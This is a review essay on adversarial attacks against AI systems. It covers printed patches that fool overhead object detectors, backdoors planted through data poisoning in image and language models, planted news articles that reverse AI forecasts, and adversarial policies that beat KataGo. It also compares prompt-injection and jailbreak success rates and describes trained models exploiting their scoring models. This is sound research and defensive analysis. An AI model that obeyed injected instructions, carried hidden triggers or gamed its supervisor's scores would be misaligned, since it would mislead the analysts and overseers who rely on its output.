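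The researchers also report that printed roof patterns, seen from about 40 metres up, cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal. From a drone at 60 metres, the range was 21% to 75%. Patterns on the ground had reduced confidence the most in the digital test but were less effective when printed, probably because small errors in placement matter more. These results cover only three cars and include no printed random pattern for comparison. The table of physical results also cites an earlier publication, so the measurements may not be new.

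In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the RAND Corporation, filmed a Jeep in the California desert from a drone, usually at 400 feet (about 120 metres). Their adversarial patterns worked when pasted into the footage, and the printed versions caused false detections in close-up phone photographs. But the researchers found no frame of drone footage in which a printed pattern worked as intended.

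The researchers suspect that the printed patterns failed because of their scale. One pattern was computed on satellite photographs in which it would have covered a square 48 metres across, but the printed version was 1.2 metres across. In a digital test, shrinking a pattern to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Most of the patterns were not trained at different sizes, so this was a fairly weak attack, although the one pattern that was trained this way also failed.

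In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared each computed pattern with a control of the same size. In simulation, the computed patterns beat the controls by at most 2.6 percentage points on any of four object detectors. They did better against some models that label an image pixel by pixel. A test with real printed decals found no effect, but it could only rule out success rates above 13.3%, so it could not rule out the 12.1% predicted by the simulation.

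Satellites are harder to deceive than low-flying drones. Each pixel in the best commercial satellite images covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so the roof pattern used by Woo and Lee would take up roughly four pixels by three, which leaves little room for detail. Military satellites may capture finer images. An attacker would also struggle to find out whether the pattern worked. *ColorFD* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the detections a model returns, but an agency would not show those to the people it is watching. An attacker could instead build a substitute model, perhaps using xView, a public set of labelled satellite images that NGA helped to assemble.

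Cruder methods need less knowledge. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, as seen at Russian air bases. A person would still recognise the plane. Hartnett and colleagues point out that cheap ways to hide or imitate objects already exist, so an adversarial pattern is worth using only if it works better. A plain tarpaulin hides a truck's details from both software and people, while a brightly patterned roof may fool the software but attract an analyst's attention.

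### Backdoors planted in advance

A patient state could also tamper with a model before an agency starts using it. Agencies and their contractors often build on public data and on models trained by others, which they can't fully inspect. Poisoning either could give the agency's model a backdoor with a secret trigger.

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, paid research teams to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a related contest involving an image model with 16 backdoors. Small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a green star, triggered the wrong answer 92% to 98% of the time. Ordinary objects in the scene, such as a fork or an apple, did so only 18% to 43% of the time. The lower figures are more relevant to overhead images, because people on the ground can move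 objects but usually can't edit the photograph.

The teams settled on two main ways to find backdoors:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast but works less well on large models.
- Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful method, but it needs much more computation.

Backdoors are harder to find because ordinary models also learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. A detector can mistake such a shortcut for a deliberate backdoor, and an opponent may be able to exploit it as they would a backdoor.

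The programme scored detectors by how likely they were to rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In one test on language models, four teams scored 1.0 when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The researchers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case the score fell to about 0.5. A similar change in another test made little difference, so the result may not be typical. It is still worrying, because a spy service that can use a trigger repeatedly may be satisfied with one that works one time in three.

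Reese and colleagues say that existing methods can weaken a backdoor once it is found, but that nobody can be certain of having removed it completely without harming the model's normal performance.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models get larger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then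 a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 100, the attack failed. An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, or pieces of text, and the standard amount of training data is about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with *P* parameters, the poisoned share of the data is therefore

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20P}$$

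The 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Publishing that many documents is easy, but the attacker also has to get them into the training data.

The experiment does not show that a state could plant a useful backdoor in an analyst's tool. An analyst would notice gibberish, so a deceiver would want something subtler, such as a model that plays down reports about one army unit. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, and they did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

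### Seeding the web with false reports

If a model searches the web for current information, attackers can influence its answers through the pages it finds, without tampering with its training. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites based in Moscow. The network republishes Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material instead of writing its own (Meduza, 2025). Daily Declaration (2025) cites an estimate of more than 3.6 million articles a year across at least 150 domains and 46 languages.

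*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard believes the network targets chatbots more than human readers, according to *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025). In July 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported on similar findings.

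The 33% figure comes from an audit of 15 falsehoods that the network was known to promote, and some prompts asked the chatbot to write the false story, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots' answers about the news contain propaganda. It also can't isolate the network's contribution, because the network's material appears on other sites too. On obscure topics, a chatbot may repeat a false claim because few reliable pages discuss it. This is only partly reassuring for an intelligence agency, since its analysts often work on obscure topics.

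### False articles and AI forecasters

Experiments with forecasting systems measure the effect of false articles more directly. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used small language models to answer 500 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models searched an archive of 17.4 million news articles but could see only those available before each forecast. The attacker could add articles but had no access to the models or their searches.

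One false article moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line, and ten moved 89%. About 12% of forecasts crossed the line when the researchers simply ran the system twice, so chance explains only a small part of the effect. In one example, five false articles raised the estimated chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent from 15% to 95%.

Being more selective about sources made matters worse. A forecaster that kept only the most relevant articles was more accurate under normal conditions but easier to mislead. The false articles dealt directly with the question, so they passed the filter more often than genuine ones. They made up 3.7 of the 5 articles it kept, compared with 4.1 of 10 for the less selective version. Labelling the articles as coming from a major news agency or an obscure site made almost no difference. (Wang and Saxena found that naming a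 source mattered a great deal to a trading agent, but their test changed the text of the report, not the publisher's label.)

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested stronger models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They also built copies of two leading forecasting systems, which run many searches and combine several forecasts. Their results on political questions are the closest to intelligence work. The last column covers only forecasts that originally contradicted the false article.

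| System | Searches that found the false article | Forecasts reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One search, one forecast | 33% | 31% |
| Copy of the AIA Forecaster | 98% | 63% |
| Copy of xAI's Grok system | 97% | 74% |

Thorough searching normally improves a forecast, but it also made the advanced systems much more likely to find the false article. The copies searched an archive of only a few thousand passages, so the real systems might find such an article less often on the open web. But Lu and Zhang's system still retrieved 84% of the planted articles from a far larger archive.

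The models could not reliably tell false articles from real ones. When Zhang and Stadie showed them one passage at a time, the models flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine news. In the AIA copy, the supervising model that combines ten forecasts mentioned the weak sourcing in its written reasoning in 29% of attacked runs. It rarely changed the final forecast, though, because its instructions allowed this only when its confidence was high.

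Two defences worked well together against a handful of articles. One filters out suspicious passages, and the other splits the archive into parts and makes a separate forecast from each. However, sixteen genuine articles with one altered fact defeated the combination. The defences also discarded 39% of the genuine news, which is a serious problem for an analyst whose job is to notice early warnings. An agency with its own archive could at least use both defences, but a system that relies on ordinary web search cannot split the archive.

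### From a planted article to a line in a briefing

In this invented example, a country is preparing an invasion and wants foreign analysts to believe that its troops are on an exercise. The example shows how a planted story could reach a briefing and what could stop it.

| What happens | What could catch it |
| --- | --- |
| The country publishes four articles about the "exercise" on sites that look like regional news outlets. | Software checks the web addresses against a list of trusted publishers. |
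| Other sites copy the articles, and the agency's software collects them all. | A person traces the copies back to where they first appeared. |
| A language model writes that "several regional outlets report a planned exercise". | The analyst opens the articles and finds that they all quote the same unnamed official. |
| A forecasting tool lowers the chance of an invasion from 60% to 25%. | The analyst runs the forecast again without those articles. |
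| The analyst drafts the line "The troops are probably on an exercise." | A colleague compares it with satellite images, which show field hospitals and large fuel stores. |
| The line goes into the briefing. | A senior reviewer asks what evidence it rests on. |

Satellite images are the strongest check on false articles because the articles can't change them. Another news site is a much weaker check because it may have copied the same story. If three independent checks each catch 70% of planted stories, only 0.3³, or about 3%, get through. If all three checks rely on the same machine-written summary, they may miss the same stories, and close to 30% could get through.

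A 2019 think-tank brief, interface's *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, suggests human approval as one safeguard when models rely on each other's output.

### What AI adds to older forms of deception

Deceiving intelligence analysts is much older than AI. In 1944 the Allies used dummy tanks, fake radio traffic and double agents to convince German commanders that the main invasion of France would come near Calais. India concealed preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests partly by working when American satellites were not overhead.

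AI mainly changes the scale of such deception. An attacker can now write thousands of articles at little cost, and they may have an effect even if no analyst opens them, because software processes them. AI also makes deception faster, since a false report can affect a summary or forecast within minutes of being collected, perhaps before anyone can deny it.

Many people now depend on the same software. Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year* reports about 20,000 Maven Smart System users. If a decoy fools a detector they all rely on, they may all get the same wrong result. Human analysts can also share a mistaken belief, but they are less likely to misread the same picture in the same way.

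Other parts of deception are as hard as ever. The false story still has to fit what the victim learns from satellites, intercepted messages and informants. The deceiver also needs to know whether the victim believes it. In 1944 the Allies could read many secret German messages and adjust their story to match. Someone who plants articles for an agency's language model normally gets no such feedback.

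### Whether analysts would notice

Intelligence analysts already assume that people lie to them, which is the best reason to expect limited harm. US standards require them to describe the quality of their sources and explain their own uncertainty. They can also compare kinds of evidence that no single opponent fully controls, which a trading program reading headlines cannot do.

Cross-checking can fail even when no AI is involved. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US agencies concluded that the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories. They relied heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up.

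Findings on how far people defer to machines are mixed. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Those with an automated aid missed about 41% of events when the aid failed to alert them, while those without one missed about 3%. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed the error.

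Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a study closer to intelligence work, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. This overtrust levelled off among people who knew the most.

Professionals may instead trust algorithms too little. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that US national security professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, which made their estimates less accurate. Discounting the advice would help when a forecast had been poisoned but make estimates worse the rest of the time. None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts against an opponent trying to mislead their software.

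Workload may matter more than attitude. On a team of 20 doing the work of 2,000, each person can check far less of the underlying material, and decision-makers can check even less. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst using a pen name, describes intelligence in the CIA journal article *ai and expertise* as work that decision-makers delegate because they can't observe the world first-hand. If analysts then delegate their reading to a model, decision-makers are two steps away from the evidence.

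Agencies could measure the risk by inserting false reports into training exercises and counting how many reach the final assessment, much as companies send staff fake phishing emails. If any agency has done this with its AI tools, it has not published the results.

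## Whether more capable systems are harder to fool

Many researchers expected adversarial fragility to fade as systems improved, so that a program that recognises images as well as a person does would no longer be misled by a little noise. Most of the experiments described so far can't test this, because the systems involved were not especially good at their tasks. The price forecasters barely beat guessing, and the most thoroughly tested trading agent ran on a cheap model from 2024. A fair test needs a system whose ordinary performance is beyond dispute. Go programs, which have beaten the best human players since 2016, come close.

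### How a poor player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to look ahead. Search size is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

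Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves. The researchers instead trained an opponent to beat one particular player:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo, so that it learned nothing from its games.
2. A new program, starting from random play, played the frozen copy many times and learned only from its own moves.
3. When looking ahead, the new program used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
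4. Once it won often enough, the researchers swapped in a stronger version of KataGo or gave KataGo more search.

The researchers could feed positions to KataGo's network and see its output, but they did not use its weights. Anyone who downloads the program has at least that much access.

The first opponent won through a technicality. It tricked KataGo into passing at a moment when the computer scoring rules favoured the opponent, although human players would have awarded KataGo the game. Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, according to Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. The team wrote a rule against such passes, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 of its games. Further training against the patched KataGo produced a different opponent, which also beat the unpatched version:

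| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but not by much given the extra computation. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo.

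The opponent plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then slowly surrounds. KataGo badly misjudges such rings. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole group.

People can also learn this strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacking program's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

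The trained opponent also beat two other superhuman programs that it had never practised against, though much less often, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those are low rates for an attack, but Gleave and colleagues say the best human players would struggle to win 1%. Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero after "a few games of trial and error", according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI. Feedback from those games improved his results, as feedback does for intruders and spammers.

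Wang and colleagues had an exact copy of the program they attacked and could practise against it for as long as they liked, which an outsider attacking a trading firm could not do. They also concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A program that learns only from games against itself gets little practice in positions it never tries to create.

### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with these rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

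Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One was the developer's own repair, which by then had run for much longer. For another, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an opponent looked for a new attack and KataGo trained against it. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was to blame. Newly trained opponents beat all three:

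| Defence | Program's visits per move | Opponent's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's repair, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Developer's repair, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Developer's repair, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
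| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. All the other attacks in the table again used rings. A human novice can easily learn to defend against every version, but KataGo apparently learned each shape of ring separately without learning the general idea.

The defences appear to have helped. Undefended KataGo lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 82% at a million, so it would probably have lost more than 80% at 65,536. The two defended versions lost 56% and 42%. The separately trained opponent's success fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much, so testing at a single search budget can be misleading.

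Defending against known attacks took relatively little computing power. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained on. Finding those attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually produce a robust Go program.

### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

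Some researchers suspect that accuracy and robustness can inherently conflict. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple task on which no model can be both highly accurate and robust.

The model must work out a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It sees one strong clue, *x*₁, and *d* weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

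The second expression means each weak clue is random noise whose average is η times the label. Suppose *p* is 0.95, *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time. Each weak clue is nearly useless alone, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right label about 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training favours the weak clues.

An attacker who can change every clue by up to 0.06 can't turn a strong clue of +1 into −1, so the model that relies on it is still right 95% of the time. But the attacker can move the average of the weak clues from +0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse, which makes the model that relies on them wrong about 99.9% of the time.

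Mixing the two kinds of clue does not solve the problem. Suppose the strong clue points to +1 and the weak clues to −1. Without an attacker, the strong clue is probably wrong, and an accurate model should answer −1. With an attacker, the same pattern usually means that the label is +1 and someone has altered the weak clues. The model cannot tell these cases apart. If its error rate on ordinary inputs is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

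$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* at 0.95, a model that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a model that uses the exact probabilities.

Defending image classifiers against attack can also make them less accurate on unaltered images. FAR.AI's essay calls this loss a "robustness tax" and gives the example of DiffPure, a defence that lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs of faces from 99.43% to 94%. Nehemya and colleagues' price forecasters also lost about ten points on clean data after retraining.

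However, the proof covers an invented task and assumes that the attacker can reverse every weak clue, which may not be possible in many real tasks. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020) that images of different classes in several standard datasets are much farther apart than the changes attackers are usually allowed to make. A classifier that is both accurate and robust to those changes is therefore possible in principle, even if current training methods don't find it. Some of the measured loss of accuracy may also come from a shortage of data, since FAR.AI's essay cites work in which more data made image classifiers more robust.

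Go is a clearer counterexample. A perfect player would do well against every opponent, so the game doesn't require a trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness. KataGo's weakness must have another cause, such as the way it learned. The trade-off is better treated as a risk in tasks with many weak clues than as a law about all capable systems. Price forecasting may well be one of those tasks.

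### Defences for language models

Language models are far more general than Go programs, and developers have published many defences for them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce material its developer has forbidden. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, typically against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program. When the team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence, success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

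Two of the defences help a model keep track of its real instructions. One marks trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team also ran a contest with over 500 human attackers. In one comparison where the fixed attacks had all failed, the human attackers succeeded in every scenario.

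These attackers had generous computing budgets and, in some tests, full access to the model. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much a criminal would have to spend. But an earlier study by Zhan and others had similar results. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), that study's adaptive attacks got past all eight published defences against indirect prompt injection, with success rates above 50%. The defences that hold up best tend to use something an attacker can't easily change, such as a record of where a piece of text came from.

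Testers have started to account for this. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent and refines the attack separately for each defence.

### The newest models

Attack success rates on the same test are falling for some companies' models. The table gives July 2026 results from a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, as quoted by Schneier on Security.

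| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic cut its rate by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. OpenAI's rate hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the later model was more capable. The rates of leading models from the same summer differed tenfold, which would be surprising if general ability protected a model. The companies' work on prompt injection seems a likelier explanation.

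Browsing results improved even more. VentureBeat reports that professional attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in a browser at a rate of 31.5% without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios, and it is weak evidence about attackers who use other methods. The same article notes that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

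Results from different tests are much harder to compare. In February 2026, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding setting failed, VentureBeat reported. Gray Swan later succeeded in coding scenarios against the newer Claude Fable 5.1, but the attacker had changed, so the result does not mean that Anthropic's models had become easier to fool.

How easily a model is fooled also depends on the setting. When Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

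OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect prompt injections in the company's own tests (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), so about one in 35 got through. In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, which gives it a reason to find such weaknesses but does not make them less real.

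Jailbreaks follow a similar pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with automated attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed tricks had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers.

An attacker who copies an old trick from the web is now much less likely to fool the best models, but one who can practise, adapt and try many times still often succeeds.

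### FAR.AI's case for a lasting gap

FAR.AI's 2023 essay argued that robustness would continue to lag behind capability, because better methods help attackers as well as defenders. Even a superhuman Go program had lost to an opponent trained with far less computing power. The essay gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale. It put the chance that they would solve it afterwards at 45%, and the chance that they never would at 35%. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe, which is a modest standard. These figures were personal estimates rather than the result of a calculation.

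The essay's greater concern is AI systems that supervise other AI. Developers often train a model using a second model to score its answers. Training then rewards whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes. This can happen without the model being trained intending to deceive anyone. The essay notes that scoring models sometimes give high marks to gibberish, and that one system trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it was not.

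The Go results suggest that such exploitation might take little effort. An opponent that started from random play was decisively beating unpatched KataGo after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, and the patched version after 6%. A scoring model may be easier to protect because developers can keep correcting it during training, but only if they notice the exploit in time.

Outsiders can also attack supervisors, as malware writers have tried to do with AI scanners. The AI Now Institute warns that instructions hidden in third-party code can hijack the AI agents that check whether the code is safe.

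### Gaps in competence and human blind spots

A more hopeful reading is that these failures are ordinary incompetence. KataGo, for example, is poor at positions that require careful counting, so it may be less of an all-round expert than its results suggest. In its essay, FAR.AI itself considers it plausible that systems with a fuller understanding would lose many of these weaknesses. Some evidence fits this reading. More search made KataGo harder to beat, and GPT-5, when used as a trading agent, acted on false reports less than half as often as a smaller model did.

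But KataGo's gap did not close when its developer trained it on examples. If weaknesses are gaps in competence, a system can evidently be far better than any human overall and still have gaps that a beginner doesn't. A forecast that these gaps will close also needs a timeframe, because firms are already using AI systems.

Others point out that people can be fooled too. Fraudsters and cults manipulate intelligent adults, sometimes taking everything they own. Veerabadran and colleagues found in 2023 that subtle image changes designed to mislead a neural network also shifted people's judgements slightly in the same direction. People may have stranger blind spots that haven't been found because experiments on people are slow and brains are harder to inspect than neural networks.

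Even if people are as easy to fool as machines, they are harder to attack in bulk, because an attacker cannot practise a million times on an unchanging copy of a human analyst.

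## Reviews and practitioner surveys: how much the attacks matter in practice

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* makes the strongest case that fragile models do most organisations little harm, because nobody has a good reason to attack them. Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris released a first version in 2023 and presented a revised one at a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society. They accept that attacks work in the laboratory, but argue that making a model robust usually costs more than the attacks it would prevent, and that an organisation can manage most of the risk more cheaply by changing the system around the model.

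### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model, which is right a share *A* of the time, with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by *z*. A share *p* of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model copes with attacks as well as it copes with anything else. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary mistake, these assumptions make the two models equally costly when

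$$z = \frac{k\,p\,A}{1 - p + k\,p}$$

If robustness lowers accuracy by more than this, the ordinary model is the better choice. Raff and colleagues mostly work with *k* = 1, which reduces the formula to *z* = *pA*. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points. Nehemya and colleagues' price forecasters lost about ten points, from nearly 70%, when retrained on altered data. At *k* = 1, that loss would be worthwhile only if at least one input in seven were an attack.

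The choice of *k* largely decides the result, however. The table keeps the accuracy at 95% and the share of attacks at 1%.

| Cost of a successful attack, compared with an ordinary mistake | Accuracy worth giving up for robustness |
| --- | --- |
| The same | 0.95 points |
| 10 times | 8.7 points |
| 100 times | 47.7 points |

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a bank that wrongly approves an honest borrower may get its money back, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. The formula can therefore support either side, and an organisation has to know its own costs before it can use the result.

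Robust models also cost more to train. If the extra cost per prediction is *D*, and *k* is 1, a mistake has to cost more than *D* ÷ (*pA* − *z*) for a robust model to save money. Suppose *D* is 10 cents and the loss of accuracy is half a percentage point. A mistake would then have to cost more than about $22. A trading firm's mistakes can easily cost that much, but a shop's bad film recommendation is unlikely to.

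The formula also treats the share of attacks as fixed. But attackers respond to success, so a firm that sees few attacks today could see many more once someone finds one that works.

### Eight published attacks, re-examined

Raff and colleagues then went through attacks that other people had called "real-world". They started from the public MITRE ATLAS catalogue and added some well-known papers. They left out cases with no detailed account elsewhere and cases that relied on human effort alone. They checked the remaining eight for six problems:

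- The attacker had an easier way to get the same result.
- The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
- Existing defences outside machine learning would largely stop it.
- The researchers used only tidy academic data and ignored the rest of the system.
- Academics attacked a realistic or real system, but it is unclear who else would want to.
- Outsiders found the weakness and reported it to the company, so criminals may never have used it.

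| Case | Main problem | Suggested remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cylance malware scanner | Outsiders reported it | A more robust model |
| Copying a translation service's model | Covered one pair of languages out of more than 5,000 | None |
| Leaked data and code from a face-recognition company | Outsiders reported it | Keep the original data offline and give shorter answers |
| Printed pattern on a hat to avoid face recognition | The pattern itself attracts attention | Have a person crop it out |
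| Proofpoint spam filter | Fooled only one part of the product | None |
| Chinese tax fraud with faked video | Other identity checks would have helped | Register in person and issue a cryptographic key |
| Bing allegedly copying Google's search results | None | None |
| Sound that fools a voice login | Needs a known room and distance | Accept only registered phones |

Only the tax fraud was clearly a crime against a working AI system. The review is useful because "real-world" in a paper's title often means only that researchers attacked a real product. But the remedies were suggested after the fact, and nobody tested them. The judgement that the spam filter needs no remedy relies on Proofpoint's own response to the discovery.

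The selection also excludes attacks that relied on human effort alone, which removes many of the simple methods that Apruzzese and colleagues say real attackers prefer. None of the eight cases involves prompt injection or false news, the two attacks that now matter most for language models.

Raff and colleagues also judge how realistic each kind of attack is, given how much the attacker knows. They consider white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access probably has easier options, such as changing a medical record directly instead of altering the scan behind it. They consider poisoning unrealistic too, but they rate evasion attacks with partial or no knowledge of the model as realistic. They cite a test in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Even a 33% success rate is attractive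 to an attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught.

The conclusion about poisoning now looks too strong. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to insert a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, and in Zhang and Stadie's experiments, a single planted article reversed many of the forecasts.

The most important limit on Raff and colleagues' argument is their own exception for governments, banks and other financial institutions, and companies whose models go into other people's software. This exception covers intelligence agencies, most trading firms and many makers of intrusion detectors. They say such organisations should list their models and the plausible attacks on each, make the highest-risk models more robust, and change the processes around them. They also expect the danger to grow for everyone else, because attacking the model will eventually become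 the easiest way in as companies fix their ordinary security problems.

### How much access outsiders have

Whether an attack is realistic depends partly on what outsiders can access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems at work and compared their answers with what published attacks require.

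Only 4.1% of the systems let outsiders both submit inputs and see the model, and a white-box evasion attack requires both. Outsiders could submit inputs to 34.6% of the systems, whether or not they could see the model. A quarter of the participants said outsiders had no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send. The last column of the table counts black-box evasion attacks from an earlier review, grouped by the minimum number of queries each needed.

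| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

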